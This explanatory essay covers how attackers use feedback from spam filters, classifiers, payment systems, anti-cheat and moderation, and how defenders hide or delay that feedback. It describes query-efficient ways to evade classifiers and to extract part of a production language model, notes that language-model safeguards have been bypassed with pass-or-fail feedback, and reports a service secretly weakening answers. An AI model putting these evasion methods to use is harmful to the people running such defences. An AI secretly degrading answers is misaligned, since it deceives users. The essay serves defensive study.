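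On 12 December 2013, Google announced in *Images Now Showing* (Rae-Grant, 2013) that Gmail would display images by default, fetching them through an image proxy on Google's own servers. The post said that Gmail had previously hidden images to protect users' computers from attack, and that the proxy now checked them for viruses. It did not repeat the concern about spammers verifying addresses.

The proxy hides the recipient's location and computer from the sender and stops the sender from setting a cookie in the recipient's browser. But the image's address can still be unique to one message, so a single request through the proxy shows the sender which message somebody opened. Google acknowledges in *Turn images on or off in Gmail* that senders may sometimes learn whether a user has opened a message. The 2013 change partly reopened the channel that Graham-Cumming had used, because a message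 from a stranger could now trigger a request when the recipient opened it, without a further click.

Gmail still withholds images if it considers a sender or message suspicious, and asks the user whether to show them. This protects users from the most doubtful mail, but it means an automatic image request shows the sender both that someone opened the message and that Gmail did not find it suspicious enough to withhold the images. According to Litmus, a company that tests marketing email, the proxy covered only people who used Gmail's website or mobile app. Other mail programs connected to a Gmail account still fetched images straight from the sender.

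*SoK* (2018), a survey of email security, describes a more thorough method in which the mail server fetches and stores every image when a message arrives. The sender then sees the same request whether or not anyone reads the message. The survey found that protection against email tracking was inconsistent at the time and usually incomplete.

On 7 June 2021, Apple announced Mail Privacy Protection, which is close to this method. Its press release said the feature would stop senders from using invisible pixels to collect information about users and would hide users' internet addresses (Apple, 2021). Apple's original description, given in MacRumors' *Apple Putting a Stop to Email Tracking Pixels With Mail Privacy Protection* (2021), says that the Mail app downloads remote content in the background regardless of whether or how the user engages with a message. Apple's current *Mail Privacy Protection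 & Privacy*, dated December 2025, says the same and adds that the requests pass through two relays run by different organisations, so that neither organisation knows both who the user is and what the user received. Both the announcement and the later page explain the feature entirely in terms of privacy.

The feature gives senders who count image requests many false signs that a message was read. Twilio's *Apple iCloud*, a guide for companies that send email in bulk, notes that a tracking image can register a message as opened while it sits unread in the inbox. Twilio marks such events so that its customers can exclude them. Bird, another company that sends email for businesses, found that requests from Apple's servers carried a distinctive identifier, though Apple could change this. Senders who can recognise the automatic requests can discard them and keep relying on requests from people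 who use other mail programs.

The feature may also fetch images less consistently than Apple describes. MediaPost reported an early measurement in which 80% of Apple Mail users saw content less than a minute old when they opened a message, which suggests that many images still loaded at about the time of reading. Cardwell, in *Apple's "Protect Mail Activity" Doesn't Work*, tested two iPhones and found that they fetched images only when the user opened the message. A specially written message could also make the phone look up an internet address as soon as the message appeared in the list, so the sender could learn that it had arrived. Apple replied that the feature was working as expected. Cardwell tested one method of connecting to a mail account and did not know whether the same thing happened to other users.

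### Hiding the reader without hiding the filter

A defence that hides whether someone has read a message may still reveal what the filter did with it, if the mail program fetches images for messages in the inbox but not for those in the spam folder. Bird had not seen Apple's feature fetch images for messages in the spam folder.

Suppose a spammer thinks a message is equally likely to land in the inbox or the spam folder. The recipient opens one inbox message in ten and never looks in the spam folder. The table shows how much one message then reveals about the filter's decision.

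| When the mail program fetches images | Chance of a request from the inbox | Chance of a request from the spam folder | Information about the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the recipient opens the message | 10% | 0% | 0.05 bits |
| Automatically, for inbox messages only | 100% | 0% | 1 bit |
| Automatically, for every message | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0 bits |

The first figure is low because a missing request usually means only that the recipient didn't open the message. If H(p) is the average information in an event with probability p, the spammer learns

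H(0.05) − ½ H(0.1) ≈ 0.286 − 0.235 ≈ 0.05 bits.

The first term is the total uncertainty about whether a request will arrive, and the second is the part due to the recipient's habits.

When images are fetched automatically for every message that reaches the inbox, a fetch no longer depends on whether the recipient opens the message. The spammer learns nothing about the recipient's reading but can tell clearly whether the filter let each message through, which gives about twenty times as much information about the filter as before. This would help an attacker using the method tried on POPFile, which depended on a person opening thousands of messages. To keep the filter's decisions secret, a defender would have to fetch images for all messages, including spam, or for none.

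The table simplifies what happens with real mail. Suped, a company that monitors email delivery, notes that an image request doesn't reliably identify the folder, since security scanners can fetch images before or after a filter sorts the message. A mail program may also fetch the images and then move the message to spam. These requests add noise, but a spammer can average much of it out by sending enough copies to enough people.

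### Rejection codes in use

Spammers still receive detailed refusals. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) examined traffic through residential proxies, services that route a customer's traffic through other people's home internet connections. The researchers ran some of these connection points and recorded what happened when spammers sent email through them.

About 76% of the attempts ended before the spammer had sent a message, often as soon as the machine connected. The receiving servers refused 76% of the remaining attempts with an error message and accepted the other 24%. The accepted mail came to 104,299 emails addressed to 939,679 recipients, though some of it may have gone to spam folders.

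The error messages often gave the reason the mail had failed, such as that the system had found the message likely to be unsolicited or that the internet address had a poor reputation. When the researchers sorted the failures by cause, 69.49% were due to the content of the email and 30.19% to blocklists of internet addresses. A spammer who can tell these causes apart knows whether to rewrite the message or switch to another home connection. The study found spammers doing both. One set of fake job offers contained tens of versions of a sentence about an attached invitation. The spammers could have used the errors to choose their wording, but the researchers did not show that they did.

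Servers send these explanations because honest senders depend on them. *An Extensible Message Format for Delivery Status Notifications* (Moore and Vaudreuil, 2003) lists several uses. A mailing list can remove addresses that fail repeatedly, and a program can match a failure to the message that caused it. The format was also meant to give reasonably precise reasons for a failure, in a form that doesn't depend on the reader's language. Without such reasons, a sender can't tell whether the address was mistyped, the mailbox was full, or the message was judged to be spam.

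A server may refuse an email for reasons unrelated to the message. Hager and Petrlic studied emails that receiving servers refused even though they passed every check on the sender's identity and complied with all the relevant rules. They traced the problem to the domain name system, the internet's directory of names and addresses, where some large organisations had accumulated more records than other systems could handle reliably. If a server returned only "not accepted", such an organisation might waste time rewriting its emails when it needed to repair its directory records.

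Senders receive so many different codes and explanations that interpreting them has become a service. Twilio SendGrid's *Bounce and Block Classifications* describes how the company sorts millions of distinct responses into seven categories for its customers. A defender could send only one of those seven categories instead of free text, which would reveal at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits per refusal. A spammer testing words could still usually tell a bad address from a blocked message, which is what they most need to know.

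### Test mailboxes and reports to senders

A sender gets no rejection code when the server accepts a message and puts it in the spam folder. Legitimate companies therefore do what spammers do and send copies to their own accounts. Mailwarm, which sells services to email marketers, advises them to use such "seeded" accounts to see which folder their messages reach. A provider that shut down test mailboxes would also take this check away from honest senders.

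Small organisations may not know how to investigate when their email is marked as spam. IBM's *The hidden email crisis that costs companies billions* describes OutVoice, a company with four employees, whose emails were going to spam and sometimes carried a phishing warning. The only remedy its founder knew was to fill in a form on Google's website and hope someone read it. The article also cites a 2024 survey in which 48% of senders said they struggled to stay out of spam. Microsoft and Google tightened their rules for large senders in 2025, which makes an unexplained spam verdict more damaging.

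As a compromise, the large providers report on a sender's mail in aggregate. Google's Postmaster Tools gives the owner of a domain daily figures, such as the share of inbox messages that recipients marked as spam and the share of messages that Gmail refused. Bulk senders need the first figure because Google tells them to keep it below 0.3%. It is based on recipients' reports rather than the filter's decisions, so a sender can have a deceptively low spam rate even when all its mail goes to the spam folder. Microsoft's Smart Network Data Services has reported the filter's decisions more directly. It gives the owner of an IP address a colour for each day: green if the filter judged less than 10% of the mail to be spam, yellow for 10% to 90%, and red for more than 90%.

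Bulk reports are much less useful for probing than a reply to each message. A three-colour rating gives the sender at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information about a whole day's mail. The sender must also prove control of the domain or address, and the providers leave out senders with too little traffic. To compare "thanks" with "meeting" using these reports, a spammer would have to send many copies of each version from a separate address and wait a day for the colours. By then, the filter might have blocked both addresses because of that mail.

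## Hiding scores: how many yes-or-no answers an attacker needs

A mail provider can rarely stop a spammer from learning whether a test message reached the inbox, but it can hide the message's score. The spammer then gets label-only answers. How much this protects the filter depends on how many more probes the spammer needs without the score, and researchers have worked out that number for many kinds of classifier.

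### Counting probes

Suppose a fraud detector blocks every payment above a secret limit, a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024. If the detector reported how far each payment was from the limit, one probe would reveal it. If it returns only a label, blocked or allowed, the attacker can start by trying $513. If the payment goes through, the limit is at least $513; otherwise, it is at most $512. Either way, 512 possibilities remain, and each further probe can halve them, so ten probes find the limit. No method can guarantee success with nine, because nine yes-or-no answers can come out in only 512 ways.

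The attacker has to send these ten probes one at a time because each amount depends on the previous answer. If each answer takes a day to arrive, the search takes ten days. The attacker can instead finish in two days with 62 probes, by sending 31 evenly spaced payments on the first day, which leaves 32 possibilities, and 31 more on the second.

If a spam filter like the toy one has 1,000 words and shows exact scores, an empty message reveals the constant and each one-word message reveals one weight, so the spammer can copy the whole filter with 1,001 probes.

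The label-only version is easiest to explain with continuous features, such as 1,000 measurements in a fraud detector. The attacker finds an input on the decision boundary and raises one feature by 1, so that the detector blocks the input. The attacker then changes another feature until the detector allows the input again. If this takes a change of 2, the other feature has half the weight. Halving the search range ten times, with one label each time, finds the necessary change to about one part in a thousand, so 1,000 weights take roughly 10,000 labels. The attacker learns only the ratios between the weights, which is enough because multiplying every weight and the threshold by the same positive number changes no decisions.

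Hiding the scores therefore makes copying the classifier about ten times as much work. The attacker can't do much better, because 1,000 weights at ten bits each come to 10,000 bits, and each label gives at most one bit. But a tenfold increase is small by the standards of computer security. Nobody could guess a password of 10,000 random bits, because each wrong guess rules out only one possibility, while a well-chosen probe of a classifier rules out half of those that remain.

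### Copying models with and without scores

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, measured the difference on the kinds of models companies then rented out. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML's services all returned precise confidence values with each label. Many of the models used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. An attacker can turn each probability back into the weighted sum and solve for the weights. Copying one model on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds and cost 7 cents, and the copy agreed with the original on every input tested.

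Attackers who saw only labels needed about 2,050 queries on average for simple two-class models, 50 times as many as with confidence values. The increase is larger than in the example above, which counts only the halving steps at one modest level of precision. At Amazon's price of a hundredth of a cent per prediction, 2,050 labels would have cost only about 21 cents.

An attacker who accepted a less exact copy needed fewer queries. In one method, the attacker trained a rough copy, queried the service on the inputs the copy was least certain about, and retrained the copy on the answers. After 827 queries on average, the copy matched the original on more than 99% of inputs. Copying a logistic regression model with more than two classes took about 26,000 queries, and copying a small neural network took about 108,000.

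Rounding the confidence values helped much less than removing them. With four or five decimals left, the attack on multi-class models worked as well as before. With two or three, it got worse but was still far better than the label-only attack. Rounding therefore gains a defender little unless it removes almost all of the score.

### Finding a cheap evasion without a copy

An attacker who only wants to get past the filter often needs much less than a full copy of the classifier. Lowd and Meek (2005) formalized this problem in *Adversarial Learning* as adversarial classifier reverse engineering. The attacker starts with one input that the classifier blocks and one that it allows, and may send any other input and see its label. The problem counts as solvable if the attacker can always find the allowed input that best suits them (for spam, perhaps the one with the fewest changed words) using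 a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the size of the classifier's description.

Some classifiers fail this test completely. If a filter allows only two messages and the spammer knows the one that suits them less, finding the other is like guessing a password. Few real filters could work that way, because honest users need to send more than two different messages.

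Weighted-sum classifiers are much easier to evade. When the features are quantities, Lowd and Meek find the weights by the method in the fraud example, then change the single feature that lowers the score most relative to how much the change hurts the attacker. Words are harder because each word is either in the message or not. Even determining whether a given word could ever tip a decision is NP-complete, so it is thought to have no efficient general solution.

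The spammer can avoid that problem by working directly on a message. They start with a legitimate message that gets through and count each difference from the sales pitch as a change. They undo the changes one at a time, keeping each result that still gets through, and then try replacing two changes with one. When neither step works any longer, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes needed to get through.

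Lowd and Meek tested this on the two Hotmail filters, running it 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. The table shows the median number of probes for one spam message.

| Words the spammer could change | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | 23,000 | 9,000 |

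The shorter lists cut the number of probes by about 90% without making the attack much harder. The median message needed 23 changes to pass the naive Bayes filter with the full dictionary and 34 with the common words. Against the maximum entropy filter, it needed 10 with the full dictionary and 12 with the common words. Even the worst results used only 50% more changes than necessary. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the search never found a useful starting point. A real spammer could try again with a different pair of messages.

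### When labels stop being enough

Nelson and colleagues also give probe counts for curved boundaries. Suppose the blocked inputs form a convex set and the attacker wants to evade the classifier with the smallest total change, summed across features. The attacker picks a trial amount and changes one feature at a time by that amount, once upward and once downward, which takes 2D probes for D features. If the classifier blocks all of them, convexity means that it also blocks every input with a smaller total change. If it allows one, the attacker has found an evasion that requires less change than the best one known so far. Either result narrows the range of possible values for the smallest change, and the attacker repeats the procedure with an amount inside that range.

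The number of rounds is

L = ⌈ log₂ ( log₂ G / log₂ (1 + ε) ) ⌉,

where G is the starting ratio between the cost of a known evasion and a cost known to be too low, and ε is how far above the minimum the attacker is willing to end up. If G is 1,024 and ε is 10%, seven rounds are enough. With 1,000 features, the attack takes at most 2 × 1,000 × 7 = 14,000 probes, or about half that against a plain weighted sum, where the attacker can work out which direction to push each feature. For this class of curved boundaries, no method can guarantee success with fewer than 1,000.

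The bound is much worse for the attacker when the allowed inputs are the convex set. The known method then needs a number of probes that grows roughly as D⁵, where D is the number of features. This growth is polynomial, but 1,000 features would require on the order of 10¹⁵ probes.

The other case is a convex blocked set with cost measured as straight-line distance. Nelson and colleagues prove that the worst-case number of probes is then at least

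[ (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1) ]^((D − 2)/2).

An attacker who accepts twice the minimum cost (ε = 1) needs at least 1.3 million probes for 100 features and about 10⁶² for 1,000. Label-only answers are a barrier here, at least to an attacker who insists on a guarantee. But a defender can't choose how attackers measure cost, and for spam, counting changed words is more natural than measuring straight-line distance.

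### What labels cost in the good-word attack

In Lowd and Meek's good-word experiment, about 62,000 probes cut the number of added words from 112 to 29 for the naive Bayes filter, and about 69,000 cut it from 149 to 9 for the maximum entropy filter. Dividing the extra probes at each stage by the words saved gives the average number of probes needed to save one word.

| Improvement | Naive Bayes: probes per word saved | Maximum entropy: probes per word saved |
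|---|---|---|
| From no feedback to any helpful words | 58 | 33 |
| From any helpful words to the most helpful | 2,000 | 5,900 |

Hiding the scores barely increases the number of probes the spammer needs in the top row. Once the spammer has a message that the filter only just blocks, one label shows whether a word helps, and an exact score would add only how much it helps. In more than 60% of the runs, the spammer found 100 helpful words in under 1,000 probes.

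Hiding scores matters more when the spammer wants the best words. To compare helpful words, the spammer adds a word typical of spam to the barely blocked message and checks which helpful words can still outweigh it. Repeating this with different spam words sorts the list. With exact scores, the spammer could rank all 23,000 dictionary words by testing each one once. Label-only answers therefore required about three times as many probes, far less than the fiftyfold increase that Tramèr and colleagues found for copying a model. The spammer only needs to know which words are best, not their precise weights.

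Lowd and Meek also made the attack harder by training the maximum entropy filter to prefer smaller weights. The spammer then had to add 60% to 100% more words and send more probes, though never more than three times as many as before. The effect was roughly the same as that of hiding the scores, but smaller weights made every attack on that filter less effective, whereas hiding scores affects only attackers who probe.

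### How people use yes-or-no answers

These counts assume that a program chooses the probes. In *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) studied human attackers. They recruited 265 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to rewrite spam and phishing emails so that a naive Bayes filter would let them through. Participants had 20 tries at each email. After each try, they learned whether the filter had blocked it and, if it hadn't, how close the new version was to the original. They never saw the filter's own score. Their pay depended on their best result.

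Some participants received answers with random errors added. The filter still blocked 77% of the submissions from those who received accurate answers, though the share fell as people gained experience. They changed about 48 words per submission on average, so a single "blocked" revealed very little about any one change. The search programs change only one or two words at a time so that each answer has a clear meaning.

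Discouragement also seems to have played a part. After two blocked submissions in a row, participants spent less time on the next one, but they spent more after an improved result. Pass-or-fail feedback shows a person no progress until a submission gets through.

The filter used only 500 words as features. Emails in which those words made up a larger share of the text were harder to rewrite successfully. Ke and colleagues conclude that reducing the number of features, a common practice, can make a filter easier to evade. Their participants were not professional spammers, who have more practice and can write programs, so label-only answers probably protect a real filter less well than they did in the experiment.

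### Label-only attacks on neural networks

A neural network's decision boundary can bend in many places, so an attacker can't recover it from one set of weights. But to evade the classifier, the attacker only needs to find a nearby point on the other side. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, a 2025 paper on these attacks, points out that an attacker who sees only labels still has to search close to the boundary, as the spammer did in the toy example.

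Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published an early method, the Boundary Attack, in 2018. It starts from an input that the classifier already gets wrong and moves toward the input the attacker wants to use, rejecting any step that makes the classifier right again. Ray search instead starts from the input the attacker wants to use and looks for the direction in which the boundary is closest. Measuring the distance in one direction to a precision of one in a thousand takes about ten labels, but the attacker can usually reject a poor direction with a single label. If the label hasn't changed at the shortest distance found so far, the new direction is no better.

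Researchers are still developing these attacks. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) searches a discrete set of directions for an imperceptible change to the input that causes any wrong label. *GuidedRay* (2026) addresses the harder task of causing a particular wrong label. The two tasks are the same for a filter that can only allow or block, because each input has only one wrong label.

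Many of these attacks measure changes by straight-line distance. Nelson and colleagues proved that an attacker may need exponentially many probes in this case, but their proof doesn't rule out the attacks. It concerns the worst-case boundary and an attacker who must find nearly the smallest change that evades the classifier, while someone altering an image needs only a change that people won't notice.

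### Hiding a language model's probabilities

A language model is in effect a classifier with tens of thousands of classes. At each position in a text, it scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, then converts the scores into probabilities. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed how much an attacker could learn from these outputs.

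The attack depends on the shape of the model's last layer, which multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a matrix to get the token scores. Since h is much smaller than the number of tokens, the scores can vary in only h independent ways. An attacker who collects the scores for more than h different prompts can find h by counting those ways, and can recover the matrix up to a linear transformation. For two of OpenAI's older models, this cost less than $20 in total and gave the attacker one layer, a small part of the model.

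OpenAI's interface returned only the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. The attacker could therefore push four tokens at a time into the top five, compare them with a fifth, and work out four scores per query.

Carlini and colleagues also tested attacks that used no probabilities. The simplest uses the halving search from the payment example to find the smallest bias that makes the model output a given token. A better version tests many tokens at once. The last column below shows the precision of each recovered score divided by the number of queries it took.

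| Attack | Queries per score | Bits of precision | Bits per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five probabilities | 0.25 | 23.0 | 92 |
| No probabilities, many tokens at once | 3.7 | 18.0 | 4.9 |
| No probabilities, one token at a time | 10 | 7.2 | 0.7 |

The one-token search stays below the limit of one bit per yes-or-no answer. The better attack learns more per answer because the model's output shows which of many tokens scored highest. Hiding the probabilities makes the attacker send about 15 times as many queries, which again only adds delay and expense.

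Removing the bias setting would have been a stronger defence, because every attack in the paper uses it. But some customers rely on it to control the model's output, and Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings could leak the same information. A milder option is to forbid queries that use both the bias and the probabilities. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped users from getting probabilities for the tokens of their own prompts. After learning of the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make it harder or more expensive.

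Pass-or-fail feedback has also been enough for attackers to get past the safeguards on some deployed language models.

### Is a hidden score only a secret?

Hiding scores seems to rely on the kind of secrecy that Kerckhoffs' principle warns against. An attacker can do without the scores by preparing the attack offline on a substitute classifier. This is called a transfer attack, and it works to the extent that the two classifiers make the same mistakes.

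The best passive attack in Lowd and Meek's experiment was an early example because it compared how common words are in ordinary English and in spam, which is nearly the calculation a naive Bayes filter makes. With the filter's training data and settings, the spammer could have calculated the exact weights this way, but had to use public text instead.

The best source of words depended on the filter. Words from Reuters news articles worked best against the naive Bayes filter, where 112 were enough, and worst against the maximum entropy filter, which took 735. Words from USENET discussion forums worked worst against naive Bayes, which took 257, and best against maximum entropy, which took 149. A spammer who gets no feedback can't tell which list to use. Even if the scores are hidden, a spammer who gets labels could mail the same pitch with words from each list and see which version arrives.

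Substitutes also reduce the number of probes in longer searches. Lowd and Meek suggest testing only the words that look best and worst in public text. The 2025 ray-search paper similarly uses substitute models to suggest promising directions for attacking neural networks, then corrects them with the target's labels. Its methods were more query-efficient than 13 earlier attacks. A defender who counts only the labels an attacker would need without substitute data or models will therefore overestimate the protection.

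The reply to this objection is that hiding scores only needs to delay the attacker. Suppose a spammer needs P days to find a way past the filter, and the defender needs R days from the start of the spam campaign to retrain it. If the spammer then has to start again, spam gets through for a fraction R / (P + R) of the time. For example, suppose the spammer can send 1,000 probes a day and wants to copy a filter with 1,000 weights, and the defender needs three days to retrain. With exact scores, P is about one day, and spam gets through 75% of the time. With only yes-or-no labels, P is ten days, and spam gets through 23% of the time.

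This result depends on the limit of 1,000 probes a day. Amazon's service answered each of Tramèr and colleagues' queries in about a tenth of a second, and at that speed an attacker with no daily limit could collect 10,000 labels in 17 minutes. Hiding scores also helps less if the spammer wants only a list of helpful words, for which labels are almost as good as scores. It doesn't help at all against a transfer attack that needs no probes, which leaves retraining as the only defense.

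Lowd and Meek found encouraging but narrow evidence that retraining works. They altered the spam in a set of 5,000 messages by adding words from a list of 1,000 until each spam message got through or had 100 extra words. They then added several copies of this set to the original training data to give it more weight, retrained the filters, and tested them on another 5,000 messages. Before retraining, the attack with the most helpful words had cut the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and by 99.9% for maximum entropy. After retraining, naive Bayes blocked 1.4% more spam than it had before the attack, and maximum entropy blocked 0.15% less.

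The defender in this experiment had thousands of correctly labeled attack messages, which in practice means many people had already received and reported the spam. The experiment also used the number of copies that gave the best results on the test data, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic. The test spam drew on the same 1,000 words as the spam used for retraining. Retraining made those words less effective at disguising spam, but a spammer might have found others by probing again, or kept a second list in reserve.

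Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Their theoretical paper leaves open whether knowledge of today's filter will still help an attacker tomorrow, and Nelson and colleagues' bounds apply only to a classifier that stays the same during the attack. If retraining changes just a few weights, the spammer can start the next search from the old word list and may need far fewer probes than the first time.

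## Delayed and silent enforcement

Hiding scores makes an attacker send more probes, but a program that gets a label in a tenth of a second can send them in minutes. A defender can also delay each answer, though this achieves little without a limit on how many inputs an attacker can test. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview based on experience at Google, advises defenders to set such a limit, keep feedback minimal, and delay it as much as possible.

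### Rounds and parallel probes

Suppose a threshold lies in one of 1,000 positions and each answer takes seven days to arrive. An attacker who halves the range with one probe at a time needs ten rounds, as with the secret payment limit, so the search takes 70 days. If the attacker sends nine evenly spaced probes together, each round cuts the range to a tenth, and the search takes three rounds, or 21 days. An attacker who sends 999 probes at once, one for each dividing line between positions, needs only seven days.

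With N positions and k probes per round, the number of rounds is

⌈ log N / log (k + 1) ⌉,

and the search takes that number times the delay. The last column below assumes that the threshold is equally likely to be in any position and that the defender closes the account behind every blocked probe.

| Probes per round | Rounds | Days | Total probes | Accounts lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
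| 1 | 10 | 70 | 10 | 5 |
| 9 | 3 | 21 | 27 | 14 |
| 999 | 1 | 7 | 999 | 500 |

If a new account costs $20, cutting the search from 70 days to 21 costs the attacker about $170 more. Cutting it from 21 days to 7 costs about $9,700 more. If accounts are free, the attacker has no reason to wait.

Delay also makes it harder to learn from several probes run from one account. When a ban arrives a week late, the attacker can't tell which of that week's probes caused it. To find out, the attacker has to use a separate account for each probe, so limiting the number of accounts an attacker can open also limits the number of useful probes.

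Attackers respond by getting more accounts. Bursztein describes limits on accounts and internet addresses as a major reason for the black market in both. He also describes underground services that test malicious files against every antivirus program. Delaying feedback from a live classifier does not affect tests that attackers can run elsewhere.

### Delayed bans in online games

Valve, which runs the game store Steam, delays the bans issued by its anti-cheat system, VAC. The system scans players' computers for known cheat programs while they play. According to *Goals and methodology*, a page of Valve's documentation for game developers, VAC marks an account when it finds a cheat but enforces the ban a few days later. One stated aim is to make it hard for cheaters to know whether VAC is detecting a particular cheat. A banned player who wants to return to servers protected by VAC has to open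 a new account and buy the game again.

The Fandom wiki page *Valve Anti Cheat* gives the delay before a VAC ban as "days or even weeks". A variable delay is harder on cheat makers than a fixed one of the same average length. A ban shows them that VAC detects their cheat, but if bans can take up to three weeks, they have to wait three weeks without one before they can trust that the cheat is undetected.

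Cheat makers don't necessarily have to pay for the accounts they test on. A seller can give different versions of a cheat to different customers and wait to see which customers complain. This tests several versions in parallel on accounts the customers paid for.

Valve also won't tell banned players which program caused the ban, according to Steam Support's *I've been VAC banned*. *What Is a VAC Ban on Steam and CS:GO?*, on the fan site csdb.gg, reports Valve's explanation that releasing the details would only help cheat developers. A cheater who ran two programs therefore can't tell which one to replace.

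This also gives a wrongly banned player little information about the cause. In *The Social Implications of having a VAC Ban*, Miller reports being falsely banned and says the ban began to affect Miller's reputation and income. The day before the ban, a new test version of Windows had come out with a bug that made applications crash and opened a debugging tool. Miller did not know that Valve delays bans, so Miller looked for the cause in the previous day's events. According to Fandom's page, there are six recorded instances of VAC detecting cheats incorrectly. Steam Support says that Valve automatically removes bans it finds to be wrong, but that bans are otherwise permanent and its staff cannot lift them.

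While Valve delays a ban, a cheater can keep spoiling other people's games. In Counter-Strike 2, a newer component called VAC Live cancels the match when it detects a cheater, according to the Valve Developer Community's *Valve Anti-Cheat*. This spares the other players the rest of the match, but the cheater learns immediately that they were detected.

### What the defender gives up by waiting

Delaying enforcement is different from delaying the attacker's knowledge of it. Valve delays both when it holds back a ban. A mail provider that puts a message in the spam folder stops the attack immediately but doesn't tell the sender.

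Suppose an attack works for three days before the defender detects it, and the attacker learns of the detection, and of the results of each round of probing, seven days late. The attacker then needs three rounds to find a new attack, as in the example above with nine probes per round. The cycle lasts 31 days: three before detection, seven until the attacker learns of it and 21 of searching. The attack works for ten of those days if the defender also delays enforcement, but for only three if the defender blocks it on detection and delays only the news.

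| Delay | Length of cycle | Share of time the attack works if enforcement waits | Share if only the news waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7 days | 57% | 43% |
| 7 days | 31 days | 32% | 10% |
| 30 days | 123 days | 27% | 2% |

Lengthening the enforcement delay soon stops helping, because each extra day slows the attacker's search but also lets the current attack run for another day. If the search takes r rounds, the share of time an attack is running can't fall below 1/(r + 1), however long the delay. That limit is 25% here (3 rounds), 9% for an attacker who can send only one probe at a time (10 rounds), and 50% for one who can send them all at once (1 round). To lower the limit, a defender has to make the attacker use more rounds, by restricting accounts or queries.

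The last column keeps falling as the delay grows, but only if the attacker has no other way to learn what happened. The calculation also assumes that the attacker must start each search from scratch.

### Posts that quietly lose their reach

Silent enforcement means acting against a post or account without telling its owner. Social platforms can often do this immediately by hiding a post from everyone except its author. Suchow and colleagues explain that platforms use shadowbans when they expect a user to get around an open ban by creating a new account.

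Users notice shadowbans in several ways, some of which are unreliable. In the Reddit survey by Suchow and colleagues, 16% of users mentioned low engagement and 10.6% mentioned a removed post. Only 2.7% said that their profile was invisible to someone helping them or in a private browser window, which is much better evidence. In the US survey cited by Ibrahim and Girmay, 44% of those who believed they had been shadowbanned had noticed a drop in engagement, and about as many had checked from a second account.

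These figures mostly describe ordinary users. Suchow and colleagues contacted only people whose accounts were at least six months old, partly to exclude professional spammers, who keep opening new ones.

Besides the search test for Twitter accounts, *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* describes a test for a suggestion ban, which stops Twitter from suggesting an account to people who are searching or writing a mention. *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024) uses Twitter's view counts to look for reduced visibility.

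Two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, show how many more views an offensive post can get when it is hidden late. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports on 100,000 users in each trial. In the 2022 trial, Nextdoor hid an offensive comment only after a member had reported it and a model had scored it above a threshold. This cut views of offensive comments by 12%. In the trial that began in 2023, a classifier scored posts and comments almost as soon as people wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

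Grüning and Katsaros think the first filter had so little effect because people saw many of the comments before anyone reported them. Nextdoor hid 98% of the comments it filtered within a week after they were posted, but that was evidently too late to prevent most of the views. Besides speed, the trials differed in which parts of the site they covered and how they defined offensive content.

Silent enforcement can also do less to discourage users from breaking the rules again. Grüning and Katsaros cite a study of Facebook, which removed some comments and notified the users who posted them, but hid others without notice. Users became less likely to post similar comments after a removal, while hiding comments had no significant effect. The study can't separate the effect of the notice from that of the removal. If the notice made the difference, a platform has to choose between teaching ordinary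 users to follow its rules and keeping spammers from learning how it enforces them.

In the Nextdoor trials, users who saw less offensive content didn't post any less of it themselves, but the trials didn't test how authors react when a platform hides their own posts from everyone.

### Declined payments without a reason

A shop and its customer need to know at once whether a payment has gone through, so a payment company cannot delay or hide that answer, but it can hide the reason for a decline. Stripe, which processes card payments for online businesses, has a decline code for suspected fraud. Stripe tells merchants in its documentation to present such a decline to the customer as a generic one, without giving any details. The generic code covers both declines for unknown reasons and payments that Stripe's own fraud tools blocked.

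Banks also send vague refusals. Stripe's *Credit card declines* lists code 43 for a stolen card and code 41 for a lost one, but describes code 05, "Do not honour", as a catch-all that gives no specific reason.

Someone testing stolen cards still learns immediately that a payment failed. Stripe's *Card declines* notes that its ready-made checkout page tells customers about a decline and lets them try again, and attackers can use it the same way. But a generic message doesn't show whether the attacker should switch cards or use the same card differently. Spammers could often make the equivalent distinction from mail servers' error messages.

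The protection depends on merchants following Stripe's instruction. An attacker who registers as a merchant might be able to read the real code, much as a spammer can check the spam folder of a test account.

Honest customers can resolve some declines but not others. If a card has expired, Stripe returns a code that identifies the problem, and the customer can use another card. After a generic decline, Stripe advises contacting the card issuer. A customer whose payment was blocked by Stripe may therefore call a bank that never refused the payment and can't explain what went wrong.

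### Hidden flags on conversations

Hiding a harmful answer from everyone except the attacker doesn't help a language-model service, because the attacker is the person who wants to use it. The service can refuse, which shows the attacker that the request failed, or it can answer and flag the conversation for review without telling the user. It could also secretly weaken the answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed in June 2026 to stop doing this for one category of requests after an outcry reported by Willison (2026).

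Anthropic described its system of hidden flags in October 2026, in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, what priority it should have for human review and whether Claude refused it, and adds a one-sentence explanation. The assessment takes little extra compute because the conversation is still in the model's working memory.

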